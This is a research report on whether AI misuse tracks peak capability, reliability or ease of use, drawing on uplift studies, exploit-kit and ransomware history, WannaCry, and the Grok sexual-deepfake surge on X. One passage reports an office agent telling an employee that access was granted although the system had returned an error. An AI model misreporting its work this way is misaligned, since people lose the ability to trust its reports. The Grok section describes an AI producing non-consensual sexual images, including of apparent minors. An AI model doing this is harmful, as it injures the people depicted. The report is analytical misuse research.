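# Reliability or Peak Capability: What Makes AI Useful for Serious Misuse

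## What peak capability, reliability and uplift mean

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, such as by defrauding people, breaking into computers or getting help with a weapon. Much of the evidence on how much AI could help with misuse comes from tests in which a developer, university group or government institute gives a model a hard task and reports whether it succeeded. The testers often provide expert support, allow many tries and switch off the safeguards (refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits). A person with an ordinary account works under different conditions, and a long time may pass between a system first doing something in a test and that person being able to count on it.

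Peak capability is the hardest thing a system has done at least once, usually under favourable conditions. Reliability is how often the system succeeds at a given task over repeated attempts. Ease of use is how little skill, time, money and equipment a person needs to get the result. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser and colleagues, 2026) uses a related term, outcome consistency, to mean that an agent succeeds or fails the same way every time. An agent is an AI model that works through many steps with tools, without a person directing each one. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent in this sense, so consistency alone does not make an agent useful.

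Tests on harmless office work show how much peak capability and reliability can differ. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) had 18 models try 507 support-desk tasks twenty times each. The tasks included refunds, changed bookings and requests for access to an internal program. Software compared the final records with the correct ones, so models got no credit for a plausible closing message alone. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model (anyone can download its files and run it), solved 476 tasks at least once, more than any other model, but only 68 all twenty times. Claude Opus 5 solved 401 at least once and 241 all twenty times. Which model is better depends on whether the user wants the best of twenty tries or an assistant that can deal with customers unsupervised.

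### The claim and its rivals

This report tests the claim that real-world misuse rises when success rates and ease of use pass a practical threshold, above which many more people use a capability, and that the first public demonstration changes little by itself. Arachne Mag's *AI's Reliability Gap*, a 2026 essay on the economy, makes much the same argument about lawful work. It argues that analysts watch what AI can do at its best, while firms hold back because its typical performance is too poor for them to delegate work to it. This argument only partly applies to misuse, because a swindler may not mind ninety-nine failures if the hundredth attempt makes money, while an accountant is responsible for every wrong figure.

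That difference is the main support for a rival view, which holds that what matters most is the first demonstration, the date on which someone first publicly shows a capability. Somebody who needs only one success and can make many attempts has most of what they need once the capability exists at all. Another rival, the smooth view, holds that harm grows in step with capability and reliability, with no special threshold. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) fits this view because it expresses the effect of AI as a multiple of the risk that existed without it.

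If first demonstrations matter most, safeguards have to be ready before the test that reveals the capability. If a practical threshold matters, there is some time between that test and the threshold, and success rates are the measure to watch. If harm rises smoothly, any line a regulator draws is somewhat arbitrary. Developers have so far leaned towards caution. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons.

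### Uplift, and for whom

Uplift is how much more someone can do with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have, such as a search engine. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it. If clerks settle 20 expense claims a day with a manual and a search engine, and 30 with an AI system, the uplift is 1.5. The paper recommends three conditions for any uplift study: people with ordinary tools, the AI system alone, and people working with the system. Testing the system alone helps show whether the people working with it contributed anything or just passed on its output.

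An uplift ratio doesn't show absolute success rates. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 20% to 100% are both a fivefold uplift, but only the second makes success certain. If nobody succeeds without AI and someone succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that result as a "novel-capability flag" that warrants the highest scrutiny. This is close to the first-demonstration view, while a finite ratio fits the smooth view better. But a small study can raise the flag by chance. If 3% of people could do a task unaided, a comparison group of thirty would still have no successes about 40% of the time, and a single success with AI would then raise the flag.

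The choice of baseline can also make uplift look small. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that studies typically compare a model with internet search, and warns against using existing models as the baseline because total risk can then rise gradually. If each of five releases lets people do 20% more than the one before, each increase looks modest, but by the fifth release people can do about two and a half times as much as they could before the first.

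Uplift also depends on who the user is. A novice has no training or experience in the field. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) also limits its novice to $30,000 in funds, which makes this user a "lone wolf". An expert already knows the steps and can often spot a wrong answer, so AI may save time without making anything new possible. A state has a high baseline because it already has staff, money and tools, but it can also pay for thousands of attempts and for people to sort through the results. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the largest estimated increase in risk was for phishing (deceptive messages) by attackers with the lowest grade of skill and resources, while the estimated risk from top-grade espionage fell. These estimates are judgements by human experts and by language models standing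 in for experts, not counts of attacks. Some companies specify the user in their rules. One threshold quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) combines a baseline of public tools, a non-expert user and the word "reliably".

### Chains and repeated attempts

Suppose an agent has to set up a new employee in ten steps, from creating a mail account to booking the safety course, and every step must come out right. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all n steps succeed with probability p^n. At 90% per step, the agent completes the ten-step job 35% of the time. At 99%, it completes the job 90% of the time, so a seemingly small improvement per step makes an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

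*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for the number of steps. Success falls to a chosen rate s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is the accuracy per step. The chance of finishing therefore falls to 50% after about 7 steps at 90% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 690 at 99.9%. Time horizons are a related measure that expresses the length of a task in human working time.

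The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that nobody repairs a mistake, and both assumptions can fail. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each and asked only for a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first step, but in the basic test, where models answered without reasoning first, even the best fell below 50% within 15 turns. Planting errors in the earlier answers made later ones worse, except in models that reason before answering. *h1* (2025) tested models on linked arithmetic problems. Given accuracy above 80% on single problems, the formula predicts more than 40% on chains of four, but the measured figure was 6.7%, and training on chains of up to three raised it to only 15.6%. So p^n shows roughly how success falls as steps are added, but it predicts any particular agent's results poorly.

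Repetition, by contrast, raises the chance of at least one success. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent that completes the new-employee job only 10% of the time has an 88% chance of completing it at least once in twenty attempts. The chance that all k attempts succeed is p^k. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that handles flight rebooking requests correctly 70% of the time. Given three requests, it gets at least one right 97% of the time and all three right 34% of the time. A test report that gives only the at-least-once figure describes something close to peak capability.

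Testers have to estimate these quantities from a limited number of runs. Given C successes in N runs, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) estimates the chance of at least one success in k attempts as the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain a success, which is 1 − (N−C choose k)/(N choose k). For example, two successes in twenty runs give an estimate of 45% for five attempts.

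Putting a benchmark average into any of these formulas is a mistake because tasks differ in difficulty. The average overstates how much retries help and understates how dependable an agent is on the tasks it has mastered. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined a small language model that solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it would have solved 96% of them within ten tries. It solved only 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems, however often it tried. In the office tests of Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 averaged 66.5% per attempt. If all the tasks were equally hard, it would have solved practically none of them twenty times in a row, but it did so on 241 tasks.

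### When retries help

Retries help only if the user can tell success from failure. In the new-employee example, 88% is the chance that at least one of the twenty finished jobs is right. A manager who cannot tell which jobs are right and picks one at random has only a 10% chance of picking a correct one.

Iyengar calculates how much an imperfect check can help. Suppose the agent succeeds at a rate p, the check accepts correct results at a rate t and wrong ones at a rate f, and the user hands in a random result from those that pass. The chance that this result is correct cannot exceed tp/(tp + f(1 − p)), however many attempts the agent makes. For the agent with 10% success and a manager who approves 90% of the correct set-ups and 20% of the faulty ones, the ceiling is 33%. With the same manager, raising the agent's success rate to 50% raises the ceiling to 82%. Reliability therefore matters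 even to somebody who can make unlimited attempts, unless their check never passes a bad result.

The gap is large in practice. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) found that with enough samples, a model produced at least one correct answer for more than 95% of problems, but common methods of picking out that answer stopped improving at around 100 samples. In Iyengar's data, the success rate from taking the most frequent answer levelled off near 43%, while the rate of getting at least one correct answer reached 98%. Adding more checkers need not solve this, because checkers often make the same mistakes. On one mathematics test, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight AI judges.

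Failures are also easy to miss. In the office tests, 85% of failed attempts ended cleanly, as if the work were finished. In one, an employee at a fictional bank asked for wider access to a program. The system returned an error, but the agent told the employee that the access was in place. The employee would soon discover that mistake, but a wrong entry in an insurance record might go unnoticed for months, and a newcomer might never recognise it.

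Checking each step, where that is possible, raises the chance of success far more than checking only the end result. If each of ten steps has a 70% chance of success, all ten succeed only 3% of the time. If someone can check each step and try it up to three times, the chance per step rises to 1 − 0.3^3, or 97.3%, and the whole job succeeds 76% of the time, with about 14 step-attempts on average. Reaching 76% by repeating the whole job and checking only the result would take about 50 full runs. This calculation assumes that a failed step spoils nothing and that the check is right. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a test that recognises a good finished product does not necessarily help in choosing between half-finished ones. Judging whether an intermediate result looks right often takes training or tacit knowledge (practical know-how gained by doing),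 so the same model can be dependable for an expert but useless to a novice.

### How a smooth rise can become a jump

Success rates often rise gradually, but risk can still jump, as the threshold claim seems to require, because it also depends on how much effort people are willing to make. Clymer and colleagues combine p(t), the chance of success for someone who invests time t, with f(t), the distribution of the time people will actually invest. If a is the number of attempts a year and D is the damage per success, expected annual harm is a × D × ∫p(t)f(t)dt, and the uplift in risk is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it. Cutting a demanding project from six months to five weeks raises the risk a great deal if most people would persist for six weeks, but only a little if everyone gives up after a fortnight.

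Their model holds the number of attempts fixed, so it leaves out people who start only because the work has become easy. Economists have a standard account of such newcomers, which Young (2006) calls "moving equilibrium" in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*. As the cost of an innovation falls, more people adopt it, each when the cost reaches their own limit.

Suppose 1,000 people in an office can let an agent file their expense reports. Checking the result takes ten minutes, and redoing the report when the agent has failed takes an hour. At a success rate p, the expected time is 10 + 60(1 − p) minutes, which is 28 minutes at 70% and 22 at 80%. Suppose also that 100 people will use the agent if it takes them up to half an hour, another 800 have limits between 23 and 27 minutes, and the last 100 want it below 20. The agent then has 100 users at 70% and 900 at 80%. If the limits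 are instead spread evenly between 10 and 60 minutes, every ten-point improvement adds 120 users. The agent improves by the same amount in both cases, so the threshold claim and the smooth view differ on an empirical question about people, which is whether many of them would act at about the same level of effort.

Lawful programming offers a recent example of AI seeming to cross a threshold. Andrej Karpathy, formerly head of AI at Tesla, wrote in February 2026 that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* reports that he had been sceptical as late as October. Bengio and colleagues report that, over roughly the same year, the coding tasks agents could reliably complete grew from under ten minutes of human work to about half an hour. That growth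 is fast but gives no sign of a single leap. Karpathy's experience shows how steady improvement can feel like a sudden change to the person using the tool, though it does not establish that thousands of other programmers changed their habits in the same month.

A jump in use doesn't prove that there is a practical threshold either. People also take up a tool because they hear of it or because others already use it. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, described crowds in which each person joins once enough others have. If people adopt a tool this way, its use can surge even though the tool hasn't changed. Young shows that these mechanisms leave different traces. If use spreads purely by word of mouth, the growth rate of the user base falls from the start. Testing for this requires an accurate count of users over time, which is hard to get because people who misuse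 a tool have good reason to hide it.

### Questions for each case

The three views predict different sequences of events. On the first-demonstration view, harm should rise soon after the first public showing, while the system still fails most of the time. The threshold claim predicts a quiet period and then a steep rise once the capability is both dependable and easy to use. On the smooth view, harm should climb throughout, roughly as fast as the success rate. Dependability and ease need separate dates, since a method can work well for specialists long before anyone puts it into a form that others can use. Where no harm is on record, a measured gain in what people can do has to stand in for it. For any given case, then, the questions are these:

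- When did someone first publicly show the capability?
- When did it become dependable, and at what success rate?
- When did it become easy, in skill, time, money and equipment?
- When did recorded harm, or measured help to users, rise?
- For whom did it rise: novices, experts or states?

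## Ready-made hacking tools before AI

Criminals and governments have used ready-made tools to break into computers for more than twenty years, so there is enough history to compare when a tool appeared with the damage that followed. A software flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the owner never allowed. An exploit is code that uses a flaw, and a patch is the software maker's fix. A specialist can take weeks to write a reliable exploit, but once it is packaged for others to use, a beginner may be able to run it in minutes. Packaged exploits are a natural place to look for a practical threshold, if such thresholds exist.

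### From specialist skill to rented service

In 2003 the security researcher H. D. Moore released Metasploit, a free framework for testing computer defences. Until then, a tester who wanted to try a published exploit usually had to find it, read it and adapt it. Metasploit put many exploits behind one set of commands. Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya (2026), in *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization*, found that in February 2026 Metasploit covered 971 of more than 315,000 published flaws. It is meant for testers whom companies hire to attack their own systems, but intruders use it too. The security company Recorded Future found more than 10,000 servers controlling malicious software in 2020, and about a quarter of them ran either Metasploit or Cobalt Strike, a commercial testing tool.

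Exploit kits had criminal customers from the start. A kit tries a handful of exploits on visitors to a web page and, if one works, installs the customer's chosen program. MPack went on sale in 2006 for up to $1,000. Blackhole, which appeared in 2010, rented for $1,500 a year. The security company Sophos traced nearly 30% of the threats it detected between October 2011 and March 2012 to Blackhole. The kit had more than 1,000 customers by the time Russian police arrested its author in October 2013. Customers didn't have to understand the exploits, but they still had to attract visitors and make money from the infected machines.

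Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, dates to 1989, but selling it as a service is much newer. Developers write the program and run the payment site, while "affiliates" break into victims' computers and share the ransom with the developers. An early service, Tox, appeared in May 2015 and took 20% of the ransom. LockBit started in 2019 on similar terms. By May 2024, according to US prosecutors, it had hit more than 2,500 victims and collected at least $500 million.

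LockBit's records also show that a rented tool can leave its users far from reliable success. Britain's National Crime Agency, which seized the records in February 2024, identified 194 affiliates. It found that 75 had never negotiated with a victim and that another 39 had negotiated but apparently never received a ransom. More than half of the affiliates therefore seem to have earned nothing, although some did real damage in their attempts.

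### The work-averse attacker

Kits and services suggest that most attackers would rather reuse an exploit than write one. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) develops this idea into a theory. Earlier studies had found that web attacks concentrated on about 100 of some 50,000 known flaws, although security standards tend to assume that attackers will sooner or later use every serious flaw they can. Allodi and colleagues propose that attackers put off a new exploit until the expected return justifies it, because a new exploit takes a large upfront investment and an old one takes almost nothing to keep running.

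Their model concerns "mass attackers", who want many machines and don't much care whose. Suppose there are N machines and the attacker's current exploits work on a share θ₁ of them. Patches arrive at a rate λ, so after time t the exploits still work on Nθ₁e^(−λt) machines. If owners patch 90% of the vulnerable machines in six months, for example, the number still vulnerable halves about every 54 days and falls to 1% after a year. If the exploits first worked on ten million machines, that leaves 100,000, which is plenty for an attacker whose old exploit is nearly free to run.

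Let C be the cost of a new exploit, r the revenue from one machine, θ₂ the share of machines within reach once the attacker adds it, and δ the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. The best time to add the exploit is then

T* = (1/δ) × ln[C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) × (θ₂ − θ₁) × N].

The first term in the brackets, C/r, is the number of machines needed to recover the cost. The second term is the number of machines gained, reduced to account for patching and impatience. Attackers wait longer when an exploit costs more or adds fewer machines. A second exploit for the same version of the same program adds no machines, so attackers should rarely bother with one.

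The formula also implies something like a practical threshold. Suppose an exploit costs as much as 1,000 machines bring in, the discount rate is 1% a day and patching proceeds at the speed above. If the exploit opens up 500 new machines, the attacker waits about 670 days before adopting it. At 2,000 machines the wait is still about 480 days, but at roughly 2,280 it falls to zero. A tool can thus improve steadily for a long time with little effect on attackers, who then adopt it quickly. Costs differ among real attackers, so the shift would be less abrupt in practice.

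Researchers can't get these dates from attackers, so Allodi and colleagues used records from Symantec's antivirus products, extracted in July 2013. The records cover more than a million computers, some of them for up to three years. The "two million attack signatures" in the paper's subtitle are about 2.3 million rows of data. Each row describes a pair of successive attacks, the delay between them and how many machines received both. The rows involve only 1,461 distinct signatures, after Allodi and colleagues dropped another 112 that could each point to more than one flaw.

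The pattern mostly matched the model's predictions. When a computer was attacked twice within about 800 days, the second attack was more likely to use the same exploit than a new one. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same exploit. Attackers generally used one exploit per software version, and they preferred flaws for which a reliable exploit was easy to build. The one clear exception was a pair of exploits for Internet Explorer 7. Both were unreliable, but the second was little more than a copy of the first, so adding it took almost no effort.

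This is decent evidence that attackers try to save effort, but weaker evidence for the full model. The ordinary regression explains 13% of the variation in how many machines were attacked when it includes all the control variables, and under 2% without the variables describing the victims. The results for server software were mixed, and the data predate ransomware services. Allodi and colleagues concede that a shortage of people able to write exploits, or difficulty finding suppliers, could produce the same slow turnover.

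Later observations are consistent with this. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* (2024) analysed 8.6 million daily observations of exploitation and found that 38% involved flaws more than ten years old, against 6% for flaws less than a year old. Some of that activity probably comes from forgotten machines still running old attack code, not from attackers choosing old flaws. But Sanabria, a practitioner, also argues in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) that opportunistic attackers have little reason to look for new flaws because years-old ones still work well for them.

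### How many published flaws attackers exploit

On a strict count, attackers exploit about 1.5% of published flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) tracked about 103,000 flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026. By late October 2026, about 1.6% of them appeared in catalogues of confirmed attacks, ranging from 1.4% to 2.4% across groups of software makers. Akhoundali and colleagues studied flaws going back to 1999 and found that 4,610 of 315,354, or 1.5%, had been exploited.

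Cyentia Institute's figure is much higher, at about 6%, because it includes activity detected by security companies' sensors as well as confirmed break-ins. In such data, "exploited" can describe anything from rare to widespread activity. Half of the exploited flaws never turned up at more than 0.02% of the organisations observed, and fewer than 5% of the flaws turned up at more than 10% of organisations.

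The share has been falling because the number of published flaws has grown faster than the number exploited. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) compares the number of newly exploited flaws with the number newly published in the same half-year. The ratio fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in early 2026. In the latest half-year, publications rose by 45% and newly exploited flaws by 10%. Some of the gap may still close, since many attacks come months or years after publication.

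Flaws with public exploit code are far more likely to be exploited. Akhoundali and colleagues found code for 7,978 flaws on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and attackers had exploited 1,398 of these, or 17.5%. The rate for the remaining published flaws works out at about 1%. The difference was smaller in Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7*, which covers almost 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020. Its percentages imply that attackers exploited about 20% of flaws with public code and 2.6% of those without, a ratio of nearly eight. Among exploited flaws, those with public code drew nearly 15 times as much attack activity, at six times as many organisations, as those without.

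It is unclear how much of this the code causes. Researchers like to write code for flaws in popular products, which criminals would want to attack anyway, and some code appears only because an attack is already under way. Kenna Security found that attacks came 98 days earlier on average when code was released before the patch, and its analysts ruled out faster detection as the reason. But they could not assign code to flaws at random, so the most attractive flaws may draw both early code and early attacks.

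Mosk's study comes closer to an experiment. In 2026 a group of large US firms got early access to an AI model that finds flaws, and they began publishing many more of them. The number of their flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds compared with other large firms, but the number that attackers exploited within three months of publication stayed at about 6.5 a month. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise, but it rules out a doubling. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the flaws with the best return, which is close to what the work-averse model predicts.

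### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue is the best-known case of a specialist's exploit becoming available to everyone at once. The US National Security Agency (NSA) built it to break into computers running Microsoft Windows. Former officials told the *Washington Post* in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years. At first it crashed so many machines that staff called it "EternalBlueScreen", after the Windows error screen, but the NSA improved it. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers later obtained and published it.

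| Date in 2017 | Event | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft issues a patch | None |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | None on the day |
| Late April | Criminals use it to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers | Lost computing power |
| 12 May | WannaCry, ransomware that spreads by itself, breaks out | Over 200,000 computers in about 150 countries; at least a third of NHS trusts in England disrupted |
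| 27 June | NotPetya, which destroys data, spreads from Ukraine | About $10 billion, by a White House estimate |

NotPetya had other ways of spreading as well, so EternalBlue accounts for only part of its damage.

The dates alone can't separate the first-demonstration view from the threshold claim. WannaCry came only four weeks after the leak, which fits the view that mass harm soon follows the first public demonstration. But the NSA had spent years making the tool dependable, and the Shadow Brokers released it as a finished program, so the demonstration, the dependability and much of the ease of use all reached the public on the same day.

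Symantec found that the WannaCry attackers had used an almost identical version of the ransomware, without EternalBlue, in February, March and April 2017, and had infected only a small number of organisations. They already had the motive, the ransom demand and most of the code. Once they added EternalBlue, which gave the ransomware a dependable way to spread, it infected hundreds of thousands of computers.

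Reliability also seems to have determined which computers were infected. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, found that about 98% of the infected computers it saw ran Windows 7, although early reports had blamed Windows XP, an old system that many hospitals still used. On Windows XP, the attack tended to crash the machine before the ransomware could infect it.

Two years later, in May 2019, Microsoft patched a similar flaw called BlueKeep. Many experts predicted a second WannaCry, because nearly a million vulnerable machines were directly reachable from the internet. Metasploit added an exploit in September, but it often crashed its targets. Researchers noticed the first mass attacks in November, when machines they had set out as bait began to crash. The attackers were mining cryptocurrency, and no worldwide outbreak followed. The exploit's unreliability is probably only part of the explanation.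 Owners may also have patched faster because they remembered WannaCry, and perhaps no state chose to build an outbreak around BlueKeep. Still, a public demonstration, a free exploit package and a large supply of targets were not enough to cause a worldwide outbreak.

### Whether packaging causes harm or follows it

People package what they expect others to want, so a popular kit may reflect demand that already existed. Ransomware supports this reading. CryptoLocker appeared in September 2013, well before Tox, and one gang ran it without renting it out. By April 2014 it had infected more than 234,000 computers, according to the US Department of Justice, and victims paid an estimated $27 million in its first two months. One change since 1989 was Bitcoin, which let a gang collect ransoms from strangers at a distance. The service model came later and spread a business that was already profitable.

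Capable criminals also manage without public packages. VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks exploits, reports that 56.4% of the 2025 flaws linked to ransomware first became known because attackers were already using them. About a third still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. When exploit code is published is therefore a poor guide to when the danger from these groups begins.

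But demand can't be the whole explanation, because exploit kits declined while criminals still wanted infected computers. Angler, the leading kit after Blackhole, disappeared in June 2016, around the time of a wave of arrests in Russia. By then, browsers were updating themselves and dropping the add-on programs that kits had relied on. This left sellers with fewer dependable exploits to put in a kit, and many of their customers switched to malicious email attachments and stolen passwords. If packaging merely followed demand, new kits should have filled the gap, but none matched Blackhole's or Angler's reach.

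The threshold claim fits states worst. The NSA used EternalBlue for years before anyone outside the agency could run it. Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, used four previously unknown Windows flaws to damage Iranian uranium centrifuges, and it became publicly known only in 2010. A state can pay specialists to make a hard-to-use tool work against one chosen target, so it doesn't need the tool to be easy. It also has good reason to keep any demonstration secret.

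States also gain from ready-made tools. The US and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya. So the worst damage from the leaked exploit came from governments that already had skilled hackers, and the leak saved them the years of work the NSA had put in.

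## Sexual deepfakes and the spread of easy tools

A sexual deepfake is an AI-made image or video that shows a real person naked or in a sexual scene, nearly always without that person's consent. As with exploits, making one first took a specialist, and later the work was packaged into a product. By late 2025, users of a large social network could generate an undressed image of a stranger by replying to that person's photo. The network restricted the feature within weeks, so the episode is a rough natural experiment in what happens when a harmful capability becomes easy to use and then harder again.

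### From face-swapping to a single photograph

The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who in 2017 posted pornographic videos with actresses' faces swapped in. Making such a video took technical skill, a powerful graphics card, hours or days of computing and often hundreds of pictures of the target. Celebrities were the easiest targets because so many pictures of them were online. Reddit banned the main forum in early 2018. In 2019, the company Deeptrace counted about 14,700 deepfake videos online, 96% of them pornographic.

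MrDeepFakes became the main hub for sexual deepfakes and stayed open until May 2025. At its peak in 2023 it held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a *New York Times* analysis. The site had about 12 million monthly users that November, but *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) puts the number who had posted images or videos there at 1,880. Most viewers may never have wanted to make a fake, but if 1% did, that would be 120,000 people, more than sixty times the number who had posted.

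"Nudification" apps removed most of the work. They turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude, and the user needs no training. The first to attract wide attention appeared in June 2019. Its maker withdrew it within days, but copies spread, and a bot on a messaging app soon did much the same. Sensity (formerly Deeptrace) found that by the end of July 2020 people had publicly shared the bot's fake nudes of about 105,000 women. The research company Graphika counted 24 million visitors to 34 nudification services in September 2023 alone. In October 2024 *Wired* found at least 50 bots on the same messaging app, with a combined total of about 4 million monthly users. Not all visitors make images, and one person may use several bots, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 1,880 contributors. Even allowing for a large overcount, they suggest that far more people were making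 fakes than in the face-swapping years.

The victims changed too, because a tool that needs only one photograph can target a classmate as easily as a film star. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) examines 24,105 sexual fakes collected from the request board of a large anonymous forum over 41 days in early 2026. About 56% showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. The comparison exaggerates the change, because MrDeepFakes, the focus of the earlier work, allowed only celebrity targets. The software that sorted the newer images was also right only 88% of the time in a test. But the change is consistent with a poll of the 2020 bot's users, in which 63% were most interested in women they knew and 16% in celebrities.

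Even in 2026, some people come to the board to ask others for fakes instead of making their own, and a small group of active producers keeps it going. The most prolific posted 780 items. Making video in particular still takes more computing power than many users have.

### Grok on X

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which shares an owner with the social network X. People can use it through its own app and website, inside X, or by mentioning its X account in a reply. In public threads, everyone can see the results the account posts, which often appear directly below the victim's photo. Most of the dates below come from the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the report of an investigation under Canada's federal privacy law for businesses.

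| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Grok's account on X starts making images from text |
| About April 2025 | The account starts editing existing images |
| July 2025 | A new model preserves a person's likeness better |
| 23–24 December 2025 | An "Edit Image" button appears on pictures across X |
| 31 December 2025 | Musk shares a Grok image of himself in a bikini |
| 8 January 2026 | X limits the account's image-making to paying users, and xAI starts blocking sexualised edits of real people there |
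| 14 January 2026 | xAI extends the blocks to the other versions of Grok |

Using data from an analytics company, Conger and colleagues found that the account posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about fourteen times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand and estimated that at least 41% of the total, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

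Two other counts give similar results. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, classed 12,995 of 20,000 randomly sampled images as sexualised. That scales up to about 3 million in eleven days, according to figures in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 an hour on one day in early January, as reported in Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The *Times* estimate works out at roughly 200,000 images a day, CCDH's at 270,000 and Oh's at 160,000. These agree fairly well, given that the *Times* counted only women while CCDH included men and children.

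All three depend on what counts as sexualised. CCDH included people in underwear or swimwear, so many of the images were less explicit than the videos on MrDeepFakes, and comparing 1.8 million images with 43,000 videos overstates the difference. CCDH also did not take users' requests into account, so its total mixes altered photos of real people with images made from text alone, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on 101 such images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

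The best data on the users and victims comes from AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), which covers 50,000 requests and 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January. About 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people were women. About 2% of the images showed someone who appeared to be under 18, and only 6% showed public figures. About 83% of the requesters appeared to be men, and 95% of the messages to Grok were replies to other people's posts.

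### Why the flood came in late December

The new "Edit Image" button can't have directly produced most of the images the *Times* counted, although the Privacy Commissioner of Canada links the heightened harm to it. The button took users to Grok's separate website, while the *Times* counted images that Grok's account had posted on X. The button had also been live for about a week of the nine-day "before" period. It may still have drawn attention to image editing.

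The account had been editing images for about eight months, and users were already asking it to undress women in May 2025. The Indian news site The Quint traced the later wave to a request on 17 December and found hundreds by 30 December, so the trend was growing before Musk took part. Conger and colleagues date the surge to Musk's posts on 31 December. After that, the public replies probably drew in more users, because each one showed everyone in the thread that the request worked and that other people were making it. This looks more like Granovetter's crowds, in which people join once enough others have, than a response to a better tool.

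### After the restrictions

Conger and colleagues report that limiting image generation to paying users significantly reduced the number of images. AI Forensics found that verified users, most of whom pay for X, made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users kept making images at the same rate, total output fell by 78%. The share of images showing people in minimal attire also fell, from 53% to below 10% by 13–14 January. Together, the two changes would mean about 96% fewer such images from the account.

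That calculation is only illustrative, and X's figure is much lower. The company told the Privacy Commissioner in March that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but didn't give the starting total. It is also impossible to tell how much of the fall came from the price, because the payment rule and the first blocks on sexualised edits began on the same day, and paying also makes users easier to identify.

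Some of the activity may have moved. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that most of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. On 20 January, the group found that Grok could still make sexualised images of individuals. xAI told the Privacy Commissioner that it could not reliably count such images on its separate app and website. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that the platform still hosted sexualised deepfakes.

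An earlier crackdown gives reason to expect that some users will move elsewhere. In April 2025 the US House passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. MrDeepFakes closed a week later. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro followed three other sites for 48 weeks and used their ordinary pornography sections to estimate how the deepfake sections would have developed without these events. Deepfake activity rose above that estimate on all three sites. On one of them the rise began before the House vote, so users moving from other sites can't explain all of it, but the study found no sign of the overall decline that lawmakers wanted. People who seek out a dedicated forum are probably more determined than people who copy a joke on a social network, so the casual users on X may have been easier to deter. The fall in the account's output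 doesn't show how many of them went elsewhere.

### What regulators found

The Privacy Commissioner concluded in June 2026 that X and xAI had broken Canadian law by using people's personal information for sexual deepfakes without valid consent. The companies disagreed. They had started a crisis response on 28 December but took more than ten days to introduce the main technical limits. The commissioner still considered the matter unresolved because the companies had not shown that their newer safeguards worked.

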